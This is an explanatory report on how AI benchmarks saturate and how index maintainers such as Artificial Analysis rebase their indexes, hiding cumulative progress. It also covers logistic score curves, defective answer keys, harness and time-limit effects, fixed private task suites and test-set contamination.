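# AI progress indicators that survive benchmark saturation and rebasing

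## What AI benchmarks measure and how they saturate

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. GSM8K, for example, consists of school arithmetic word problems, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in open-source software, and a model gets credit for each bug fix that passes automated tests. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only when a community of researchers adopts them as a shared basis for comparing methods.

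The frontier is the set of best-performing models at a given date. A benchmark's headroom is the part of its range that those models have not yet reached. An index combines scores from several benchmarks into a single number. An anchor is a model, human group or task whose value the makers of a scale fix by definition so that the scale keeps its meaning. The Celsius scale, for example, fixes the freezing point of water at zero.

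A score also depends on the harness, meaning the software, tools and limits within which a model attempts a task. In data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% without extended reasoning on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American high-school mathematics competition. On the same questions, it scored 47% with room for 16,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, 53% with 32,000 and 58% with 64,000. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells outside testers to publish such settings next to their results. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins evaluators from nine countries and the European Union.

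A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models, and Epoch AI estimates that most benchmarks reach this point within one to three years. The pattern predates chatbots. On ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, the best accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage point the following year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing and found that a large fraction quickly approached saturation. Developers then move to harder tests and index maintainers rebuild their indexes, so this year's numbers are no longer directly comparable with last year's.

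### Why total change matters

Some people use benchmark scores as a warning of dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur break into a computer network or carrying out AI research with little human help. They usually start from a judgment about the models of a particular time. For example, a government office may have concluded in early 2024 that existing safeguards were adequate for the models then on sale. Whether that conclusion still holds depends on how much more capable today's models are than those of early 2024, and hardly at all on how much they improve on last month's release.

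Launch announcements tend to compare a new model with its immediate predecessor, but small improvements compound. If each of twelve successive models makes 20% fewer errors than the one before, no single launch looks alarming, but the twelfth model makes 93% fewer errors than the model the office originally assessed.

In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described this trap and called it shifting baselines. He argued that biologists who assess fish stocks take the abundance they saw at the start of their careers as normal and measure later losses against it. The next generation starts with a smaller stock and takes that as normal. Each generation then reports a moderate decline, and nobody reports the collapse because the older baselines are no longer part of the comparison.

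Unlike declining fish stocks, AI capability grows, and a generation of models lasts only months, so an analyst who entered the field in 2025 may never have worked with the models of 2023. Old catch records still count fish in a unit that anyone can use today, but an old benchmark often cannot measure new models at all because of how scores behave near the top of their range.

### The curve that links capability to score

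A score of 100% is a hard limit, whereas capability has no obvious one. As a model improves, its score on a given benchmark therefore tends to trace an S: almost flat while nearly every task is too hard, steep in the middle, and almost flat again once only a few tasks remain. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function. Epoch AI writes it as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

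Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and a modest gain in capability raises a model's score from near zero to near the maximum. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a smaller α and takes longer to saturate. The discussion of common scales below explains how to estimate C, D and α from real scores.

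The quantity inside σ is the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of getting a task right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. At a score of 50%, the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are zero. Adding one unit to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, which raises the score from 50% to 73%. A model at 95% has odds of 19 to 1. The same one-unit gain raises its odds to about 52 to 1 and its score to 98%, so it adds only 3 points near the top of the range, compared with 23 in the middle.

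| Log-odds | Score | Points gained over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | |
| −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 |

As scores approach 100%, a benchmark needs more questions to detect the same small gain in log-odds equally well, because the resulting change in score shrinks faster than the random error. If p is the score, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), while the random error from a limited number of questions is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). A benchmark on which models score 95% therefore needs about five times as many questions as one on which they score 50%. At 99%, it needs about 25 times as many.

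Saturation makes differences harder to detect in ordinary research as well as in league tables. *SimGuide* (2026) studied ways to represent a user's preferences for an AI agent, making five comparisons between methods with each of three models. All five differences were statistically clear with Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, but only three were with GPT-4o and two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the two stronger models, the competing methods already produced perfect results on many tasks, and the differences that were not statistically clear were mostly the smallest ones.

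Raw scores can also mislead about the speed of progress. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scored 7%, and GPT-5 (August 2025), at its high reasoning setting, scored 91%. The two intervals are about equally long. Scores rose 6 percentage points in the first and 84 in the second, fourteen times as much. In log-odds, they rose about 2 units and then 4.9, roughly two and a half times as much, though the first figure is uncertain because rounding matters more for a score as low as 1%. Progress probably did speed up in the second interval, because reasoning models arrived then, but most of the apparent acceleration comes from the shape of the curve.

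### Ceilings below 100% and floors near zero

Benchmark scores often can't span the full range from 0% to 100% that the plain logistic curve covers. Some tasks have a wrong answer in the key, and others are impossible as stated, so the best attainable score c is below 100%. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options yields about 25%, so the lowest realistic score g is well above zero. The formula score = g + (c − g) · σ(α(C − D)) accounts for both limits.

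Correcting for defective tasks matters most when scores are near the maximum. Suppose 8% of a benchmark's tasks are defective and give no credit for correct answers. A model that scores 90% appears to have 10 points of headroom but has only 2. Anyone who keeps using the benchmark will see scores almost stop rising and may conclude that the models have stopped improving.

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected working repairs. If those tests rejected every correct repair, even a programmer who solved every task could not score above about 84%, three points over the record at the time. A model can exceed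 that limit if its repair passes an overly narrow test by luck or if it saw the expected solution in its training data. Even so, defective tests accounted for much of the gap between the record and a perfect score.

Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level questions across many disciplines, had a similar problem. *HLE-Verified* (2026) first checked the exam's questions and answers, then revised the faulty ones, and compared eight leading models on the original and revised versions. Average accuracy was 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose original question or answer had errors. The faults included ambiguous wording, answer keys with the wrong units, explanations that contradicted the official answer, and answers that depended on contested facts.

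Even after the answer key is corrected, grading can introduce errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts sorted apparent mistakes into three kinds: the model was wrong; the model was right but the automatic grader failed to recognize its answer, often because the model had written the formula in an equivalent form; or the problem itself was defective. Only the first kind is evidence about capability. After this regrading, leading physics benchmarks were close to saturation.

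Faulty answer keys can also raise scores. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports an audit of 1,682 multiple-choice software engineering questions from the APTBench benchmark. The audit classed 727 of them (43.2%) as invalid because the official answer was either wrong or not the only correct one. In one question, two options were identical, but only one was marked correct. The audit used an automated review with a scoring guide, so individual verdicts may be wrong. But if a test's defect rate is anywhere near that high, a difference of a few points between two models means little.

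A benchmark can be too hard to show progress. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests programming in deliberately obscure languages, with 80 problems in each. All five models tested, under five different prompting strategies, scored 0% in most of the combinations of language and difficulty above the easiest level. Models can improve a lot while still scoring zero. Suppose a model's log-odds of solving each of 80 equally hard problems rise from −8 to −6, a gain as large as the one that lifts a score from 50% to 88%. The expected number of solved problems rises from 0.03 to 0.2, and the improved model still has about a four in five chance of scoring zero. The published scores would stay flat and later seem to jump suddenly.

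A hard benchmark is therefore poor at distinguishing between models when it is new and scores are near zero, and again when it is older and scores are near the maximum. One model can face both problems at once. In Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. Neither score is much help in comparing it with a slightly better or worse model, and an observer with only these two tests would have had to wait for a much stronger model before OTIS Mock AIME became informative.

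### How many benchmarks are saturated, and which last

Until recently, people mostly judged by eye whether a benchmark was saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) introduces a numerical measure. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level attainable in practice. It distinguishes this from stagnation, in which the top models score about the same but well below that ceiling. A later advance may then separate them again, as happened with the first version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

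The saturation index is calculated from the five best scores on a public leaderboard. It equals exp(−R²), where R is the difference between the first and fifth scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that difference. The index is near 1 when the difference is much smaller than its uncertainty, and falls toward zero as the difference grows relative to the uncertainty. Saturation is classed as very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, and low or very low below that. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has since applied the index to seven further benchmarks of writing ability.

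Five of the worked examples show how it behaves. The scores date from around the end of 2025, and new models can change any of these levels.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between 1st and 5th (points) | Uncertainty of the gap (points) | Saturation index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.92 | Very high |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.99 | Very high |
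| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.77 | High |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 0.55 | Moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 0.22 | Low |

LiveBench shows where the formula departs from the definition. It has the highest index in the table even though its top models scored about 79%, and Akhtar and Reuel themselves interpret the bunching of those scores as stagnation. The formula has no term for the distance to the ceiling, so the index measures how closely the top models' scores cluster, whatever the cause.

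The saturation index depends on the uncertainty estimates. For MATH-500, where top scores range from 98.2% to 99.2%, the textbook formula for 500 independent questions gives an uncertainty of 0.7 points. The study's figure is 3.4 points, which is the result of treating the 500 questions as only about 22, the square root of 500. Some allowance of this kind is reasonable, because questions in a benchmark resemble one another and a model's answers vary from run to run. But the choice of allowance greatly affects the result. With the textbook figure, the index for MATH-500 would be 0.14 and its saturation low. The ranking of benchmarks is more reliable than the count of how many exceed a given threshold.

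With that caution in mind, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and Reuel scored with the index showed high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high band. The benchmarks came chiefly from the technical reports of major AI developers. Akhtar and Reuel also recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, number of questions, languages, answer format, citations, known defects, who wrote the questions and whether the test data were public.

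Older benchmarks were more often saturated: 54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those released within the previous two years. On its own, this trend was not statistically significant, but in a regression that included all the properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated, but this relationship was no longer significant after allowing for age. Requiring free-form answers instead of multiple choice did not reduce saturation. Benchmarks in several languages seemed to saturate less than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

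The finding on size partly follows from how the index is defined. More questions reduce the uncertainty, which lowers the index even if every model's score stays the same. With the square-root allowance, a benchmark at 0.90 would fall to about 0.66, from very high to moderate, if it had sixteen times as many questions and the same top scores. The finding is still useful to a designer who wants to separate close competitors, but it does not show that models take longer to master a large benchmark.

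Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, including ARC-AGI and the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Hard, could still distinguish between models despite long exposure. However, crowdsourced benchmarks are also older, and experts tend to write harder questions. The data therefore cannot show whether expert authorship itself keeps a benchmark useful for longer or whether equally hard questions by other writers would do the same.

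Many evaluators keep test questions private, mainly to stop models from scoring well on answers they have already seen rather than to slow saturation. In the result that drew most attention, Akhtar and Reuel found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. They list private test sets among the safeguards that do not prevent saturation. That wording is stronger than the evidence supports, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the chance of saturation, from 48% to 24%, two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. The study gives no sign that secrecy offers strong protection, but it does not rule out a substantial benefit.

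The study compares benchmarks at one moment rather than following each from release to saturation. It can show how often scores crowded together at the top and which properties tended to accompany this, but not whether changing one property would have changed the outcome. For example, benchmarks with documented defects were more saturated, which could mean that defects speed saturation or that researchers look harder for defects in old benchmarks that models have nearly solved. To isolate the effect of keeping questions secret, researchers would have to split one pool of questions at random, publish half, and track models on both halves for several years.

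Selective reporting and incomplete leaderboards also distort benchmark comparisons. Developers stop reporting tests that no longer make their models look good or distinguish between them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without published scores on MATH-500 or the general-knowledge exam MMLU, but adds that cost or marketing may explain some such omissions. A leaderboard that lacks the newest models can make scores on a benchmark look more or less tightly clustered than they are.

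A high index can still be informative, because if the tasks are sound and the top models solve nearly all of them, those models have the skill the benchmark was meant to test. That is important to know when the skill is dangerous. Akhtar and Reuel worry most about saturation on a benchmark with known defects, which can persuade officials that a question about capability has been settled when it has not. They point out that laws and official procedures often rely on fixed lists of tests, which cannot be replaced as fast as the tests stop being useful. They recommend that evaluators publish the uncertainty and the spread of the top scores along with the best score. Regulators could then see when a benchmark has stopped distinguishing the best models, but not how much those models have improved since.

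## How changing the tests hides cumulative progress

When an index saturates, its maintainers usually introduce harder tests. The best models then immediately score lower, even though they haven't changed. This is called rebasing, which means changing an index's tests, weights or reference point so that its scores start again from a new level.

Most indexes are weighted averages, which allows an exact definition. In a given version of an index, the score of a model m is

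I(m) = w₁s₁(m) + w₂s₂(m) + … + wₙsₙ(m),

where s₁(m) is the model's score on test 1, w₁ is the weight of that test, and the weights add up to 1. Maintainers rebase the index when they change the tests, the weights or the scoring in such a way that an unchanged model gets a different I(m). The distance between last year's record and this year's therefore has two components: what better models gained, and what the maintainers' changes added or took away. Comparing the two records mixes these components, which often have opposite signs.

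The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a good example because its publisher documents changes to its tests in detail. Artificial Analysis tests language models independently of their developers, and VentureBeat reports that developers and business buyers watch its rankings closely. The highest score on the index fell from 73 in December 2025 to 65 in November 2026, despite fast progress that year. Artificial Analysis estimates the random error at less than one point either way, which is too small to explain the fall.

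### What maintainers change

The most visible form of rebasing is replacing a test. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 and kept its weight in the index at 10%. Claude Fable 5.1, then the leading model, scored 91.4% on the old version and 52.0% on the new one, so this change alone lowered its index score by 0.10 × 39.4, or 3.9 points.

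Maintainers can also make a test harder by dropping the questions that models have mastered. The current index uses 40 of the 70 research-level physics problems in CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis left out the other 30 in October 2026 because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. A model that matched that score and also solved the other 30 would score 84% on the full set. The 30 dropped problems couldn't help rank the seven models, but they could still have shown how much those models had improved on older ones. In January 2026, the best model scored 11.5% on the first version of CritPt.

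Changing an index's weights has a similar effect, even when every test stays the same. In early September, Artificial Analysis cut the weight of Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 16% to 10%, so the test's contribution to Fable 5.1's index score fell from 14.6 points to 9.1. The effect on the total score depends on where the freed weight goes. Some of it went to GDP.pdf, a new test of reasoning over long professional documents, on which Fable 5.1 met every criterion in only 26.2% of tasks.

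A new reference point matters for tests that have no natural zero. In GDPval-AA, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, judges compare pairs of answers, and each model gets a relative rating like those used in chess. Artificial Analysis re-anchored these ratings in June 2026 by fixing human experts at 1,000. The index at that time converted ratings into scores by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, and gave the test a weight of 20%, so moving every rating by 100 would have moved every model's index score by one point.

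Finally, maintainers can change the grader or the harness. On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis began using a new AI model to grade three tests and updated the tasks and grading of a fourth. It reported that most models' scores changed by less than a point and that the largest increase was 2.7 points. After rounding, the published scores of the three leading models each rose by 2 points, while the launch of Claude Opus 5 two weeks earlier had raised the record by only 1. Limits on time and effort also affect scores. Artificial Analysis used to stop programs in SciCode, a test of scientific programming, after 60 seconds. In September it raised the limit to 300 seconds, so slow but correct programs no longer counted as failures.

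### Why they change it

A saturated test takes up weight in an index without helping anyone choose between models. Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so even a perfect score would have raised its index score by only 1.4 points at the old weight. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June 2026, saying it "no longer distinguishes frontier models sufficiently." In September it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for the same reason.

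Users also want an index to reflect the work they now give to models. The index still contained competition mathematics in early 2025, but by the end of 2026 it contained office projects, business workflows and changes to real software. Artificial Analysis has also moved toward private tests so that developers cannot tune their models to the questions. Tests with private questions or answers grew from 20% of the index in June 2026 to 60% in October.

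Changing the tests breaks the series. Artificial Analysis wrote in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches. It then went ahead because the frontier was moving so quickly. Version 4.0 had lasted five months, version 4.1 seven weeks, version 4.1.1 four weeks and version 4.2 less than a week. Models saturate tests sooner when progress is fast, so the series tends to break most often in the periods when someone tracking cumulative change needs it most. This problem isn't limited to weighted averages. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has also revised its task suite.

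### The index from version 3.0 to version 5

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a full version history. The table below combines that history with the reasons given at each launch and the highest scores just before and after each change. It treats versions 4.2 and 4.3 as one step because they came out within days of each other.

| Version | Added or upgraded | Removed | Stated reason | Top score before and after |
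|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January 2026) | GDPval-AA; AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge and guessing); CritPt | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge); LiveCodeBench (programming); AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Restore headroom; test economically useful work | 73 → about 50 |
| 4.1 (June 16) | New versions of GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and a customer-service test | IFBench | IFBench saturated; more weight on agents | 64.9 → 60 |
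| 4.1.1 (August 6) | New grader for three tests; update to the customer-service test | None | More reliable grading | 61 → 63 |
| 4.2 and 4.3 (September) | AA-Briefcase (long office projects); GDP.pdf; AutomationBench-AA (business workflows); Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPQA Diamond; the customer-service test; Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Less saturation; more realistic tasks; less gaming | 66 → 53 |
| 5.0 (October 27) | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software); Terminal-Bench-Science; new versions of CritPt, AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam | GDPval-AA; SciCode; AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | Current real-world tasks; mostly private tests | 58 → 58 |

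By version 5, the index had dropped all ten tests used in version 3.0, though it included later editions of two of them, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The December record of 73 and the November record of 65 therefore have no test in common.

October's change is the hardest to notice because the top score, held by Claude Opus 5.5, stayed at 58 points. Scores lower in the ranking changed a great deal, as the comparisons below show.

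### Adding up the gains

A better estimate of progress counts only the gains that models made while the rules stayed the same. In this simple form of linking, the leading model at each change has a score under both the old and the new rules, and later gains are counted from its new score. Statistical offices do much the same with consumer prices. When they change the basket of goods, they price the old and the new basket for the same period and join the two series there.

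| Version | Top score at the start | Top score at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | about 50 (GPT-5.2) | 64.9 (Claude Fable 5) | 14.9 |
| 4.1 | 60 (Fable 5) | 61 (Claude Opus 5) | 1 |
| 4.1.1 | 63 (Opus 5) | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 3 |
| 4.2 | Fable 5.1 in first place | Fable 5.1 in first place | 0 |
| 4.3 | 53 (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 5 |
| 5 | 58 (Opus 5.5) | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 7 |
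| Total | | | 30.9 |

The frontier thus gained about 31 points between January and November 2026, but the leader's published score fell from 73 to 65 because of version changes. These changes lowered the leader's score by 23 points in January, 4.9 in June and 13 in September, raised it by 2 in August, and left it unchanged in October, for a net loss of 38.9 points (73 + 30.9 − 38.9 = 65).

Several of these figures could be off by a point. Some reports put GPT-5.2 at 51 in January rather than 50. Artificial Analysis regraded the physics test in November, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Opus 5.5 at 59, which would reduce the last gain from 7 to 6. The gain of 5 on version 4.3 also spans two small revisions, one to the judges and one to the ratings, because the 58 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* is a score on version 4.3.2.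 A range of 29 to 31 points covers the January and November discrepancies. Both ends of that range give the right direction of change, unlike the published records.

### Why the sum is not a true total

Adding gains across versions of a test assumes that a point is worth the same in every version. If it were, switching versions would shift every model's score by the same amount. Scores from models tested on both versions show whether this holds.

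| Change | Model | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | −5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |

In June the scores of the three leading models each fell by about 5 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell by 11. Converting scores between the two versions therefore gives different results depending on which model is used to link them. Adding Gemini's 11-point drop to Fable 5's score of 60 on version 4.1 would give it 71 on version 4.0, where it actually scored 64.9.

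The scores of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, show the same thing within a single week. On September 3, Willison (2026) quoted Artificial Analysis as finding the two models tied at 61. On version 4.2 of the index, released the next day, Astra led by 4 points. By September 9 the index had moved to version 4.3, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a 6-point lead over Sol. Neither model had changed, and because they were tied on the earlier version, no conversion factor applied to those scores could produce the later gap.

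Part of that new difference is real information. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.9%, a gap that adds 1.9 index points at the test's 10% weight. The best models had all scored close to 90% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so that test had little room to show such a gap. An index version understates progress as its tests saturate, and the linked sum therefore understates it too. If Artificial Analysis had kept the August version, the index would have shown no advance from Astra's predecessor to Astra.

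Version 5 stretched the scale again. Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers, and the score difference between the lowest and highest settings is a property of the model. Between version 4.3 and version 5, this difference rose from 10 points to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 20 to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The leader's advantage over the best open-weight model, which anyone can download now or will soon be able to, grew from 3 points to 12.

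These three comparisons imply different conversion rates. The frontier's 7-point gain on version 5 would equal 3.5 points on version 4.3 at the rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, 4.8 at the rate for Sonnet 5.5, and less than 2 at the rate for the open-weight gap. Each rate depends on which skills the new tests emphasize and how the models compared differ in them. The linked sum is still a sign that the frontier rose substantially, but "31 points" has no fixed meaning and can't be used to show that one half of the year brought twice as much progress as the other.

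The change in the open-weight gap also shows how news reports can mislead. Artificial Analysis announced that open-weight models "fall further behind in v5," which accurately describes the scores. The gap widened because the harder tests, especially those on scientific work and expert knowledge, exposed a difference that the earlier mix had mostly hidden or weighted lightly. A reader could easily conclude instead that open-weight developers had lost ground in October.

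### What readers of the index could know

Artificial Analysis lists every change to its index in a public version history, and its announcements usually give reasons. Without these records, nobody could do the arithmetic above. Artificial Analysis could reply that it built the index to compare current models and never offered it as a historical series, but at least one reader has tried to use it as one, and old scores are harder to find than the list of changes. In August 2026, the newsletter writer datamager wanted to know how much the best model had improved since January 2025, saw that the top score had fallen from 69 a year earlier to 61, and had to recover past leaderboards from the Internet Archive.

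The second half of the reply does not fit how Artificial Analysis presented the index. In June 2026 it described the index as a metric for "assessing model intelligence and tracking AI progress." In August its home page included a chart titled "Frontier Language Model Intelligence, Over Time," based on version 4.1.1.

That chart was more careful than a simple list of past records because it used one version of the index throughout, so readers would not have seen the drop from 73 to 50. But this approach works only while the publisher can score older models on the new tests, and each harder set of tests pushes those models closer to the flat bottom of the score curve. Version 5 made the approach impractical for at least one outside user, Globaia, which runs a public dashboard on AI risk. Globaia dropped the index in November 2026 because the publisher had re-scored only the newest models,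 so the index could no longer show developments since 2023.

Artificial Analysis now uses its new Progress Index, a statistical scale meant to stay consistent across years, for the charts of capability over time in *AI Trends*. It still uses the Intelligence Index to compare current models.

The current Intelligence Index shows which models lead on today's tests and by how much. Claude Fable 5.2 is at the top with 65 points, about two-thirds of the scale. In December 2025, the top score was 73. A reader who compared the two scores would naturally conclude that AI had got worse, or at best stood still while the tests got harder. The current score alone gives readers no reason to suspect that the frontier has gained some 30 points since January.

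Throughout those eleven months the record score on the index stayed between 50 and 73, because Artificial Analysis made the tests harder as the models improved. A government office that had decided in December 2025 to review its safeguards once the index reached 80 would still not have begun the review a year later.

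## Fixed task suites kept secret and unchanged

The most direct way to avoid rebasing is to build one suite of tasks, keep it secret and never change it. Evaluators would give every new model the same tasks under the same conditions, and could then compare a score from 2031 with one from 2026 without conversion. This is difficult because scores depend on more than the tasks.

| What must stay fixed | How it can drift | How to hold it steady |
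|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Software packages, websites and online services that the tasks rely on change | Store copies of everything and run the tasks offline |
| Answer key | Evaluators discover errors in it | Keep every model's answers and regrade them all |
| Grader | A company withdraws the AI model that marks the answers | Grade with test programs or a downloadable model |
| Harness | Developers improve the tools and prompts around the model | Archive the original harness and keep using it |
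| Time, token and hardware limits | Servers get faster, and models reason for longer | Set limits so high that models rarely reach them |
| Number of attempts | Some testers run each task once, others count the best of several tries | Fix the number and report the average |

### How scores drift when the tasks stay the same

The 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review and automated checks before release, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the tasks, repaired 28 of them and released the result as version 2.1. Some faults had been there from the start, such as tests that enforced a requirement missing from the instructions. Others appeared later, when outside software or online resources changed. Release notes from Terminal-Bench (2026) list nine tasks affected in this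 way.

When the researchers ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions, the ranking hardly changed. But Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored about 12 percentage points higher on the repaired version, while the two weakest agents scored lower. The repairs therefore matter little for choosing between agents, but anyone tracking progress would have seen a large gain even though the model had not changed.

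Leaving the faults alone would not have solved the problem. Buchanan and colleagues point out that stronger models find valid solutions that the test writers did not foresee and the tests reject. Such faults have little effect on scores while models are weak but a larger one as models improve, so a strictly frozen grader can understate progress at the frontier.

Maintainers can repair a task suite without losing the series by using a versioning rule that Terminal-Bench introduced with version 4.0. Under this rule, testers must run the models again if the tasks, tools or resources change, but can regrade the old answers if only the grader changes. An evaluator who stores all answers from 2026 onward can therefore correct a grading error in 2029 and apply the correction to every year. Changes to the tasks are harder to handle because testers then need the old models.

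Time limits can matter as much as the grader. Buchanan and colleagues found that, at the default limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in one harness than in another, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini was 30 points. When they gave the agents more time, the first gap closed and the second shrank to 5 points. The slower harness had mostly been running out of time on tasks that the model could do. So even if a suite keeps the same limit in minutes for years, a model's score can rise because its developer made it respond faster.

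Hardware has a similar effect. In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, the most and least generous server settings produced scores 6 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task. Frontier models rarely use all of it, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reaches the limit, and future models may work for much longer.

Freezing the harness makes models easier to compare, but it may understate the ability of a model whose developer trained it with other tools. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. A long-running series could use the original harness for continuity and also report each model's score in the best current one.

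The suite also needs a rule for the number of attempts per task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from run to run. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. Counting only the best run raises the score, because a model that solves a task half the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries.

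AI graders are the hardest component to preserve, because their owners can withdraw them. Artificial Analysis uses three commercial models to check answers to the office projects in AA-Briefcase against a list of criteria, and always assigns each check to the same model. Results stay comparable only while all three models remain available. When one is withdrawn, the evaluators must regrade the stored answers with its successor or accept a break in comparability. The break can be noticeable, as with the August 2026 grading update described above. Programs that inspect the finished work avoid this dependence, but they cannot judge the quality of an essay or a business plan.

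### Contamination and the limits of secrecy

Contamination means that a model's training data include test questions or answers, so the model can get credit for remembering them. Researchers can sometimes detect this afterwards, but they cannot undo it. *M-GATE*, a 2026 benchmark of grammar and translation, warns that the risk grows as a benchmark ages, which is a problem for fixed suites because they are meant to remain valid over time.

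In a controlled experiment, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained dozens of small language models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size, while further training on fresh text reduced the effect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some publicly released models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. Denying credit for the leaked questions cut some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking.

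The usual defense is for evaluators to keep some tasks private, or "held out". Held-out tasks can also be used to check public ones, because a model that has memorized the public questions should do worse on private questions of equal difficulty. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with both kinds, made this comparison for 47 model configurations. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at about 0.97, no model stood out as doing better on the public questions, and the typical difference was well below the measurement error.

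The result is good evidence that leaks had not distorted that ranking, but weaker evidence about what happens after several years of exposure. A boost that all models shared could also go undetected, because a question they had all memorized would look easy.

Keeping the questions private does not hide their subject or style, so a high score on unseen questions does not rule out heavy preparation for that kind of test. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained one version of its English-French models on the test sets of public benchmarks, then tested it on benchmarks left out of that training. Scores rose on some of these too, by up to 17 points on the medical test CareQA. The model may have picked up useful knowledge, exam technique or both.

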